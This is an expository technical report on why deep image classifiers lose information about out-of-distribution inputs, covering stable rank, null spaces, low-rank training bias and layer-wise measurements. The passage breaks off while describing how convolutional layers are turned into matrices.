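# How deep networks lose information about inputs unlike their training data

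## Unfamiliar inputs and the ways a network can lose information

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat, ship or truck. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on many labelled pictures. A well-known weakness is that a network trained only on animals and vehicles will label a handwritten digit as an animal or a vehicle, often with high confidence. One explanation is that the network suppresses most of what makes such a picture distinct, so the label depends mainly on what the picture has in common with others from the same source. *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks* (Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues, 2024) develops this explanation most fully. People use "losing information" to mean at least three different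 things, and how strong a claim the explanation is depends on which one is meant.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and each layer turns the list that reaches it into a new list. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, write the operation of layer $\ell$ in a form that, without a scaling factor, reads

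$$\alpha^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)}\alpha^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^{(\ell-1)}$ is the incoming list. The matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the layer's weights, which determine how much each incoming number counts towards each outgoing one. The vector $b^{(\ell)}$ holds the bias parameters, constants that the layer adds and that are the same for every picture. The function $\phi$ then acts on each number separately; a common choice replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights and bias parameters, which then stay fixed. Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, apply one small weight matrix to every patch of the picture, using arithmetic of this same form on each patch.

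The list of numbers that a picture produces at a given layer is its features, or representation, at that layer. It is convenient to think of the list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, because arrows have lengths and directions. The last layer turns the final features into one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores $o_1, \dots, o_K$ into probabilities:

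$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_i e^{o_i}}.$$

The category with the highest probability becomes the label.

This formula has no output for "none of the above". The probabilities sum to one for any picture, which assumes that every input belongs to one of the training categories. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed-world assumption. The formula also compares scores only with each other. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier shown a photograph of both animals. The classifier outputs 0.5 for each, however strong the evidence for both. It must also label a photograph of a cactus as a cat or a dog.

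Training does not fix this, because it rewards a network only for separating the categories in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell trucks from cars. The network does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog happens to share a feature that the network uses to identify trucks, the network classifies it as a truck, possibly with very high confidence.

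### Near and far

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, even if that particular input was not used in training. An input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). In many experiments on this subject, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, and then feed it pictures from other collections.

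Some of those other collections differ from the training data much more than others. For a CIFAR-10 network, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) puts CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in a hundred other categories) and Tiny ImageNet in the near-OOD group, because their pictures also show particular objects. The far-OOD group contains the handwritten digits of MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, surface textures and photographs of scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level statistics. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping. For networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand varied categories, the same paper notes that the split is based on how hard the pictures are to detect rather than what they show. So for these networks, a finding that near-OOD pictures are harder to detect is partly true by construction.

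An OOD input can belong to a new category or show a known category in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon given to a network trained on photographs. Li and colleagues call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. Most of the evidence on information loss concerns new categories, but some concerns new domains.

Researchers compute a score for each input and often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separate ID from OOD inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This report uses "ID–OOD separability" to mean how well the two kinds of input can be separated at a given layer.

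AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are badly misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST digits and tested it on random noise. The network classified the noise as digits with an average probability of 91%. This probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher values. By contrast, Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. A score based on the distance between an input's features and those of the training categories reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

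### Strong directions and weak ones

A weight matrix scales vectors by different amounts depending on their direction. The singular value decomposition, which exists for any matrix, shows these amounts by writing the matrix as $W = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$, called the singular directions, are perpendicular directions in the space of incoming features. Each has a non-negative singular value $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $S$. Multiplying a vector along the $i$-th singular direction by $W$ makes it $\sigma_i$ times as long and points it along the $i$-th column of $U$.

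Where $\sigma_i$ is zero, nothing gets through. All the directions that a matrix maps to zero make up its null space. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, spell out the consequence. If $Wz = 0$, then

$$W(x + \lambda z) = Wx$$

for every $\lambda$, so the features can change without limit along $z$ while the layer's output stays exactly as it was. A matrix with more inputs than outputs always has such directions. The approximate null space is a looser notion that also takes in directions with very small singular values.

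The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is a poor guide in practice, since, as Ipsen and Saibaba point out, a tiny change to the entries can alter it. A singular value of one billionth counts as much as a singular value of ten. The stable rank discounts weak directions:

$$\mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, even for a matrix of full rank with thousands of rows. It is one measure of effective dimension, the general name for how many directions a set of weights or features uses in practice, and researchers compute it for the spread of the features as well as for the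 weights.

Stable rank can be misleading because the largest singular value is in the denominator, so one very strong direction can lower it on its own. For example, a matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 and one of 10, adapted from an example by Ipsen and Saibaba, has a stable rank of 2, even though it preserves the length of vectors along a hundred directions. Removing the strong direction raises the stable rank to 100. A low stable rank therefore shows that a few directions dominate, but the matrix may still preserve the others.

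### A layer with three coordinates

Suppose, for example, that a layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10, the second by 5 and the third by 0.05, and has no bias or activation function. Its singular directions are the three axes. If the training images vary along the first two axes and hardly at all along the third, a typical familiar input might be (3, 2, 0). Two unfamiliar inputs, both from another dataset, are (0.3, 0, 3.6) and (0.3, 0, −3.6).

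| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | (3, 2, 0), length 3.61 | (30, 10, 0), length 31.6 |
| Unfamiliar input | (0.3, 0, 3.6), length 3.61 | (3, 0, 0.18), length 3.0 |
| Second unfamiliar input | (0.3, 0, −3.6), length 3.61 | (3, 0, −0.18), length 3.0 |
| Distance between the unfamiliar inputs | 7.2 | 0.36 |

All three inputs have almost the same length before the matrix multiplies them, but they differ in alignment, the share of an input's length that lies in the strong directions of the matrix. The alignment is 1 for the familiar input and about 0.08 for the unfamiliar ones, so the familiar input is ten times as long as the others afterward.

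The two unfamiliar inputs also end up close together. The distance between them shrinks from 7.2 to 0.36, while the part they share grows from 0.3 to 3. The part peculiar to each input goes from twelve times as large as the shared part to about a seventeenth as large. The mean of the pair, (0.3, 0, 0) before the layer and (3, 0, 0) after it, is their dataset bias. Uematsu and colleagues use this term for what the inputs of one collection have in common, as measured by the centre of their features. It is unrelated to the bias parameters, which are the same for every collection.

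Even the length of the output now separates the familiar input from the unfamiliar ones perfectly, but the unfamiliar inputs have become harder to tell from each other. An OOD picture may thus be easy to detect as OOD at a layer that retains little of its content, so good ID–OOD separability at a layer is no evidence that the layer preserves that content.

### Destroyed, faint or unused

The layer has not lost information in the strict sense, because the matrix has rank 3 and dividing the outputs by 10, 5 and 0.05 recovers the inputs exactly. Information is destroyed only when different inputs give the same output, since no method can then tell them apart. That would happen here if the third multiplier were 0 instead of 0.05. The rank would fall from 3 to 2, but the stable rank would still be 1.2500 to four decimal places. So the stable rank does not distinguish a layer that destroys the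 weak directions from one that only shrinks them.

Real networks can destroy information, since many layers have fewer outputs than inputs and replacing negative numbers with zero is irreversible, but the loss is hard to measure. The natural measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that it fails in networks without randomness whose function $\phi$ always rises, because the mutual information between input and features is then either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Earlier work had reported a gradual loss, but only after sorting the features into bins. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) likewise explain that such binned estimates track how tightly features cluster,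 not a unique loss of information. In the example, bins of width 1 with edges at half-integers would put both unfamiliar outputs in the same bin and indicate a loss that has not occurred.

Networks do not seem to need to discard information about their inputs to classify well. *i-RevNet* (2018) introduced a network that allows exact recovery of the input from its last convolutional layer, and the network matched the accuracy of comparable ordinary networks on ImageNet. This result does not show whether ordinary networks discard information.

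The example layer makes information faint. The third coordinate is still there, but it has shrunk from 3.6 to 0.18, and noise with a typical size of 1 would swamp it while leaving the familiar input perfectly recognisable. After four such layers in a row, with their strong and weak directions lined up, the individual part would be less than a hundred-millionth of the shared part. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot preserve such a small difference once a layer adds the two parts together, so information that becomes faint enough is destroyed.

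A faint signal can still be readable. Without noise, someone who knows where to look can recover it by multiplying the third coordinate by 20. Researchers test for readable information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor, on a layer's frozen features. The probe's success measures decodability, which is how well some property of the inputs, such as the true category of OOD pictures, can be recovered from the features. The result depends on the reader, here the probe, as well as on the features. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the example of encrypted messages, which in the classical sense carry plenty of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the code. It therefore defines information relative to a limited class of readers. Processing can increase this usable information,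 as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, although it can never create information that was absent from the input. If a probe fails, the property may be gone, or it may be present in a form too faint or too tangled for that probe to recover.

Finally, information may be strong in the features but have no effect on the label because the classifier does not use it. Suppose the example layer feeds a last layer that takes the first coordinate as the score for category A and the second as the score for category B. The third coordinate could then be a thousand times larger without changing the label. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) points out the same arrangement in ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its last layer maps 2,048 features to 1,000 category scores, so at least 1,048 directions in the features cannot affect the scores. A change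 outside this null space can also leave the label the same if it adds an equal amount to every score, because the softmax probabilities do not change.

The ResNet-50 case also shows that whether information is lost depends on where in the network it is measured. Information in the null space of the last weight matrix is absent from the scores but fully present in the features one step earlier. Anyone who claims that a network loses information about OOD inputs needs to specify the layer and what is reading from it.

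### The account in three steps

Other researchers had connected unfamiliar inputs with null spaces before Uematsu and colleagues, at Toshiba, the University of Tokyo and the research institute RIKEN, published their 2024 paper. Cook and colleagues had built a detection method on the idea, and Idnani, Madan and colleagues, in *Don't forget the nullspace!* (2023), had traced some failures on new domains to test data that lie in the null space of the learnt features. The 2024 paper follows the process through the whole depth of the network and adds a claim about which wrong labels the network outputs.

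1. In the deeper layers of a trained network, the weights are low-dimensional: a few singular directions are strong and the rest are weak. The change comes abruptly, at a depth that the paper calls the transition layer, where the stable rank of both weights and features drops sharply.
2. The features of ID inputs align with the strong directions and keep most of what is characteristic of them. The features of OOD inputs lie largely in the weak directions, so most of their individual detail disappears.
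3. What remains of an OOD input is mostly dataset bias, apart from the network's own bias parameters. The label therefore follows from what the whole collection has in common, and pictures from one collection pile up in a few categories.

The paper supports this with measurements at each layer of several networks and limits the claim to networks trained on fairly few categories.

The example shows how the last step could work. With the first two coordinates as scores, both unfamiliar inputs receive scores of 3 and 0, and softmax gives category A a probability of 95% in each case. The values that distinguished them, +3.6 and −3.6, do not affect the result. If the inputs in another unfamiliar collection share 0.3 on the second axis instead of the first, their scores are 0 and 1.5, and category B gets 82%. The two collections therefore get different labels. If bias parameters dominated instead,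 both collections would tend to get the same label, because those constants do not change with the input. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

The account needs a further premise, that what OOD pictures have in common overlaps with the strong directions of the weights more than their differences do. Low-dimensional weights alone do not guarantee this. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 network receives digits. According to the paper, features related to digits cannot pass through the network's weights, yet the repeated appearance of digits moves the centre of the features away from the origin. But a weight matrix can also shrink what the inputs share. If the two unfamiliar inputs had shared +3.6 on the third axis, the layer would have shrunk that just as it shrank their differences. The shared 0.3 comes through because it lies along a strong direction.

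In the second step, the paper says that low-dimensional weights "eliminate most information from OOD samples", which most naturally means that the information is destroyed. Stable rank and alignment can show that the information becomes faint, but it would take decoding experiments to show that it can't be recovered. Neither result would establish whether the classifier would have used the information anyway.

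## Theory: why trained weights favour few directions, and what follows for unfamiliar inputs

Uematsu and colleagues' account starts from trained weights with a few strong singular directions and many weak ones. Theorists have several partial explanations for this pattern, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) build on one of them in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* to argue that unfamiliar inputs produce small outputs. The explanations rest on different assumptions, and some concern the weights while others concern the features. Extending either kind to unfamiliar inputs is the weakest part of the theory.

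### Rank cannot grow with depth

One limit applies to every network, trained or untrained. Near a given input, a layer acts almost like a matrix, its Jacobian, whose entries record how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The Jacobian of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and multiplying matrices cannot raise their rank:

$$\mathrm{rank}(AB) \le \min\{\mathrm{rank}(A), \mathrm{rank}(B)\}.$$

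Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) use rules of this kind in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* to prove that the rank of a network, measured from the input to each layer, never increases with depth. Once a layer maps a direction of change to zero, no later layer can recover it. But the rank can stay the same, as in a chain of rotations, which has full rank at any depth.

Feng and colleagues describe network rank as a measure of the information flowing across layers. To make that precise one has to add noise, since mutual information is uninformative in many noiseless networks. Suppose that inputs vary along the $i$-th singular direction with standard deviation $s_i$, independently and following a normal distribution, and that every output number carries independent noise of standard deviation $\tau$. The mutual information between input and output is then

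$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i^2 s_i^2}{\tau^2}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

As the noise shrinks, each direction with a non-zero singular value contributes about $\log_2(1/\tau)$ bits plus a constant, so the total grows like $r\log_2(1/\tau)$, where $r$ is the rank. The same reasoning applies to a smooth non-linear layer near each input, with $r$ replaced by the local rank, which is the rank of the Jacobian at that input. When the noise is very small, a layer with lower local rank transmits less information.

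At ordinary precision, the strength of each direction matters too. The earlier example layer multiplies its three inputs by 10, 5 and 0.05. If the noise is 1 and the inputs vary by 1 along each axis, the three directions carry 3.3, 2.4 and 0.002 bits. For unfamiliar inputs that differ only along the third axis, by 3.6, the layer transmits 0.02 bits. If the noise were 0.001, it would transmit 7.5 bits. The local rank is 3 in every case, so you can't tell from the rank whether a weak direction is usable.

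### Weight decay and forgetting

Matrices of random starting weights almost always have full rank, so low-rank weights must come from training. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small batch of $B$ training examples, computes how the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\mu$ sets the step size. Many researchers add weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks all weights by a fixed proportion at every step.

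Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, show that SGD and weight decay together push weight matrices towards low rank. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the matrix $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the incoming feature vector and $\delta$ records how the loss responds to the layer's outputs. This matrix has rank 1 at most. A convolutional layer adds one such term for each of its $m$ patches, so a batch contributes a matrix of rank at most $mB$. Unrolling $n$ steps of training gives

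$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} + U, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(U) \le mBn.$$

The first term holds everything older than $n$ steps, including the random starting weights, and it fades exponentially. What remains is a mixture of recent updates. If $\mu\lambda < 0.5$ and the size of the matrix settles, in the sense that the ratio of its norms at successive steps tends to 1, then late in training the matrix, rescaled to norm 1, lies within $\varepsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

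$$\frac{mB\log(2/\varepsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

The proof requires no assumptions about the data and covers residual and convolutional networks. Galanti and colleagues also tracked the norm ratios of several networks, and the ratios did tend to 1.

The bound is very loose. An experiment designed to show that it can be informative used layers 10,000 wide, batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008. At a generous tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound is about 7,100, which is below the layer width. With the more usual batches of 128 and weight decay of 0.0005, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is nearly four million, far above the width of any ordinary layer. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) reports a stronger bound for ordinary SGD with weight decay.

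The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. Other architectures, including VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, behaved similarly. The count was only slightly linked to accuracy on new ID images, so the low rank seems to be mostly a by-product of how the networks were trained.

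For unfamiliar inputs, the form of the gradient matters more than the bound. An update $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the feature vector of a training example, responds only to the part of an incoming vector that lies along $u$. Late in training, a fully connected layer therefore responds mainly to directions that recent training features span. If an OOD input's features have a component perpendicular to all of those directions, only the small remnant of the initial weights acts on that component. Galanti and colleagues do not discuss OOD inputs, but this follows from their decomposition. The effect is significant only if the training features occupy few directions, since features that spanned the whole space would leave nothing perpendicular to them.

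### Depth and the dimension of features

In deep networks, the features of training inputs tend to occupy few directions. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) measures this with the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between the features of different inputs. Effective rank here means the entropy of the matrix's singular values after scaling them to sum to one. It is largest when the singular values are all equal and approaches zero as one comes to dominate.

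In one experiment, Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks 1 to 16 layers deep, with 32 units in each layer, and passed 256 random inputs through them. Before any training, deeper networks produced features with lower effective rank. This was still true after training to zero error, when the deeper and shallower networks fitted the same data equally well. The pattern also appeared with optimisers that use no gradients, such as random search. Huh and colleagues conjecture that as depth increases, a larger share of possible weight settings produces low-rank features. They support this with experiments but do not claim to prove it.

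Training adds to the effect. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked a differently scaled effective rank of the features in fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10. This rank fell sharply after a short initial phase, to as little as 1/300 of its earlier value in the largest fully connected network. Compression can also go too far to be useful. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), agents performed poorly once the effective rank of the last hidden layer reached 1, because by then the layer's units output zero for every input.

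Random deep networks already have a bias towards few directions, but they compress digits and aeroplanes alike. The bias alone therefore cannot explain why networks lose less information about familiar inputs than about unfamiliar ones. The difference must come from training, which determines which directions the network preserves.

### Small weights at a given margin

In a separate line of theory, low rank arises without explicit weight decay. Consider a classifier with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a single output $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted label. The margin of a training example is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose the network has no bias parameters and uses ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network has $L$ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^L$ and leaves every predicted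 label unchanged. Mathematicians call such a network homogeneous.

With the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, or the similar logistic loss, training can always reduce the loss further by enlarging the weights, so they grow without limit. Their direction can still settle. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, start from an earlier result about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss falls far enough, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem

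$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights. The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Among the weights that let a deep network solve a task, those with the smallest total squared size have low rank. A layer cannot lengthen a vector by more than a factor of its largest singular value, so for an input of length at most 1 to produce an output of size at least 1, the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1. The squared size of the weights is the sum of all the squared singular values, so strength in extra directions increases it. A deep network can keep this sum small by solving the task in a few layers and using the others to pass the answer along. Passing a number that may be positive or negative through ReLU takes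 two neurons, one for each sign, so each of these other layers needs about two strong directions.

Timor and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose some network of depth $k$ classifies the training data with margin 1 and none of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) above $R$. Then in the optimal network of greater depth $L$, and at least equal width,

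$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_F} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}}{R}\right)^{k/L}\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}.$$

Each ratio on the left is one over the square root of a stable rank. As $L$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $1/\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. Convergence can be slow: with $k = 5$ and $R = 10$, the bound corresponds to a stable rank of about 5.6 at 20 layers and 2.5 at 100.

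The bound applies to the optimum, but gradient flow is only known to reach a stationary point, which may be worse. Training can also fail to find low-rank weights in small networks. Timor and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks of width 2, trained with squared error on two data points. They proved that gradient flow from small starting weights does not reach the available rank-one solutions when the angle between the inputs is between 90 and 180 degrees. In their simulations, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and none of those ended near rank one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) calls the work on low-rank bias in non-linear networks "rather sparse", in contrast with the many results for linear ones.

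When a task needs several dimensions, a deep network with small weight norm keeps several rather than one or two. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) considers the smallest squared weight norm a network needs to represent a function, divided by the depth. As depth goes to infinity, this quantity lies between the largest rank of the function's Jacobian and the function's bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions the function can pass through at some intermediate point.

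### From low rank to small outputs

Kang and colleagues try to explain why predictions often drift towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become less familiar. This solution is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each category in the training data. Their theory covers a simplified case with two categories, the exponential loss, gradient flow, and ReLU networks that have no residual connections, no normalisation and, at first, no bias parameters. Inputs have length at most 1.

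**Proposition 4.1** concerns familiar inputs. It assumes that the network gives each of $N$ training examples a margin of at least $\gamma$ and that no layer has a largest singular value above $C_0^{1/L}$. All the layers together can then lengthen a vector at most $C_0$ times. For fresh ID inputs, the average length of the features at any layer $j$ is, with high probability, at least

$$\frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma - \text{an error term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}\right).$$

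A network that fits the training data with a good margin, and has enough data relative to the size of its weights, will usually also have a good margin on new ID inputs. A good margin requires a large output. If the layers above $j$ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $C_0$, a large output requires reasonably long features at layer $j$.

The error term contains a constant $C_1$, which must be at least $C_0^{3L/2}$. For $C_0 = 2$ and $L = 20$ layers, this is about a billion. Unless $C_0$ is very close to 1, the guarantee needs far more data than any standard image dataset contains.

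**Theorem 4.1** concerns unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that some shallower and narrower network fits the training data with margin 1, and that gradient flow then trains a deeper and wider one. According to the theorem, every layer $j$ of the trained network has one favoured direction, with a matrix $A_j$ that projects features onto it. If at any layer the projection $A_j f_j(x)$ of OOD features has an average length of at most $\varepsilon$, the average size of the final output is, up to a constant factor, at most

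$$C_0\left(\varepsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

for some constant $C_2$. The intended mechanism is simple. A layer that is almost rank one nearly annihilates features perpendicular to its favoured direction, and the layers above can only lengthen the remainder $C_0$ times.

This is correct for exactly rank-one layers, but the theorem as stated does not prove the collapse. As $L$ grows, both factors in the second term tend to 1, so the bound tends to $C_0(\varepsilon + 1)$. Inputs of length at most 1 already produce outputs no larger than $C_0$, so the bound adds nothing in very deep networks, where the layers should be closest to low rank.

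The problem comes from two steps of the proof. The proof splits each matrix into a rank-one part of strength $\sigma$ and a remainder. If the Frobenius norm is at most $c\sigma$, the remainder is at most $\sigma\sqrt{c^2-1}$, which vanishes as $c$ approaches 1. The proof drops the $-1$, so its bound on the remainder does not vanish. Restoring the $-1$ would not be enough, because $c$ does not approach 1. The bound of Timor and colleagues contains a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ that does not depend on depth. Kang and colleagues keep this factor until the last line of their derivation, where they absorb it into a constant raised to the power $1/L$, so its effect fades with depth. With the factor restored, $c^2 - 1$ tends to 1, and the bound permits a remainder as strong as the rank-one part.

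That agrees with the two neurons of the relay layers, so a two-category classifier may have two equally strong directions. A revised theorem could project onto two directions instead of one, but a stable rank of 2 would not be enough to prove it, because many weak directions can together produce the same value. The original proof also assumes that gradient flow reaches the optimum, and it treats a bound on the average over layers as if it held for every layer.

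Even a valid version would mainly concern confidence. In a ReLU network without bias parameters, halving the input halves the output but doesn't change its sign, so the sign still determines an OOD input's label, even when the output is tiny. The label can fall back to a default only when a constant term is large enough to outweigh the shrunken signal.

Proposition 4.2 supplies such a constant by adding one bias parameter $b$ to the final output. If gradient flow converges in direction, the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples closest to being misclassified. With 60 margin points labelled +1 and 40 labelled −1, the bias favours +1.

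Kang and colleagues note that the bias matches the optimal constant solution if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the two mixes can differ. If 90% of the training examples belong to category +1, the optimal constant output for the exponential loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, but a balanced set of margin points would give a bias of zero. The proof also weights all margin points equally, although their weights generally differ in the corresponding problem for linear classifiers.

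The proposition leaves out dataset bias, which in the account of Uematsu and colleagues is most of what survives of an unfamiliar input.

### Residual connections, normalisation and aligned inputs

Layers in practical classifiers are seldom close to rank one, and the theory for two categories gives no reason to expect them to be when there are ten or a thousand. A network with several strong directions can still suppress the others, but an unfamiliar input can then pass through along more directions.

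In a residual network, a block adds its input to its output, so it computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. If the example layer were such a block, its multipliers would be 11, 6 and 1.05. The two unfamiliar inputs $(0.3, 0, \pm 3.6)$ would become $(3.3, 0, \pm 3.78)$, slightly further apart than before. The block would therefore preserve differences along a direction that the weight matrix alone would shrink. The result of Galanti and colleagues holds for residual networks, but it bounds the rank of the weight matrix without accounting for the added input.

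Even with residual connections, the detail that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs can become faint relative to what they share. After two such blocks, the shared part has grown from 0.3 to 36.3, while the distinguishing part has grown only from 3.6 to 3.97. Without the residual connections, the figures would be 30 and 0.009. Residual connections therefore greatly slow the loss but do not prevent it, at least when successive blocks favour the same directions. *Transforming Rank* (2026) analyses the feedforward blocks of modern networks and likewise finds that the skip connection (another name for a residual connection) routes the gradient around a branch that reduces rank. The placement of normalisation determines how much the branch contributes relative to the skip connection, and therefore how much rank survives.

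Layer normalisation also complicates arguments about vector length, because it rescales the features of each input to a standard size. It would enlarge a short OOD vector such as $(3, 0, 0.18)$ about tenfold, to the length of a familiar input's vector, so the input would no longer look weak. The third coordinate, which carries the input's individual detail, would still be only a seventeenth as large as the first.

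Batch normalisation can have the opposite effect. In a trained network, it divides each coordinate by the spread of that coordinate in the training data. If familiar inputs vary by only 0.01 along some coordinate, an OOD value of 0.18 there becomes 18. Batch normalisation can therefore amplify the variation that the preceding weights had nearly removed. Kang and colleagues compared networks with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found similar trends in all of them. Normalisation did not undo the pattern in those networks, and the paper's theory does not explain why.

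The features of some unfamiliar inputs do not shrink. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. These adversarial digits had longer feature vectors than ordinary digits at every layer, and the network's outputs for them were further from the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the alteration aligns the features with the weights.

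A second exception came from image noise rather than an attacker. In a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces, blurring the images moved the outputs closer to the constant solution, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them further from it. The noise made the network's feature vectors longer and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

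### Where unfamiliar features fall

Both exceptions bear on the premise that OOD features tend to fall outside the favoured space, which the theory does not prove. Theorem 4.1 applies only to OOD features that do fall outside it. Kang and colleagues offer the premise as a hypothesis, on the ground that the network was not trained on such inputs.

High-dimensional geometry partly supports the hypothesis, because a random vector with 512 entries typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction. But feature vectors have no negative entries after ReLU, so they usually overlap. For example, two long vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero have a cosine similarity near zero, but applying ReLU to both raises it to about 0.32. A layer may therefore preserve what all inputs have in common even when it loses their differences.

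Earlier layers also restrict the directions OOD features can take in later ones. If one layer were exactly rank one, every input would leave it and the following ReLU along one of the same two directions. An OOD input's feature vector might be much shorter than a familiar input's, but it could not point in a new direction. OOD features could therefore have low alignment with the favoured space only before or at the first rank-one layer. Real networks fall between this extreme and a network that suppresses nothing, so the depth at which OOD features diverge from the strong directions, if they do, has to be measured.

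## Measurements of rank, alignment and noise at each layer

Uematsu and colleagues examined four image classifiers to find the depth at which OOD features diverge from ID features. VGG-13 and VGG-16 are plain chains of layers, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have residual connections. The researchers trained each network on CIFAR-10 from ten random starts and reported medians and quartiles. They used CIFAR-100 for near-OOD images, and SVHN and MNIST for far-OOD images. They did not use any OOD images to train the networks or choose settings.

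Training ran for up to 1,200 passes through the data, with batches of 128, weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0. At these settings, the rank bound of Galanti and colleagues is too loose to give a useful prediction. All four networks also used batch normalisation.

### Turning a convolution into a matrix

Stable rank is a property of a matrix, but a convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of a grid. Each position holds one number per channel. Written as a single matrix, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 grid would have 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

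Uematsu and colleagues use the much smaller matrix that acts on a single patch. If the kernel (the window that slides over the grid) covers $F_y \times F_x$ positions, and the layer has $H$ input channels and $H'$ output channels, this matrix has $H'$ rows and $H F_y F_x$ columns. For the layer above, a 3-by-3 kernel gives 64 rows and 576 columns.

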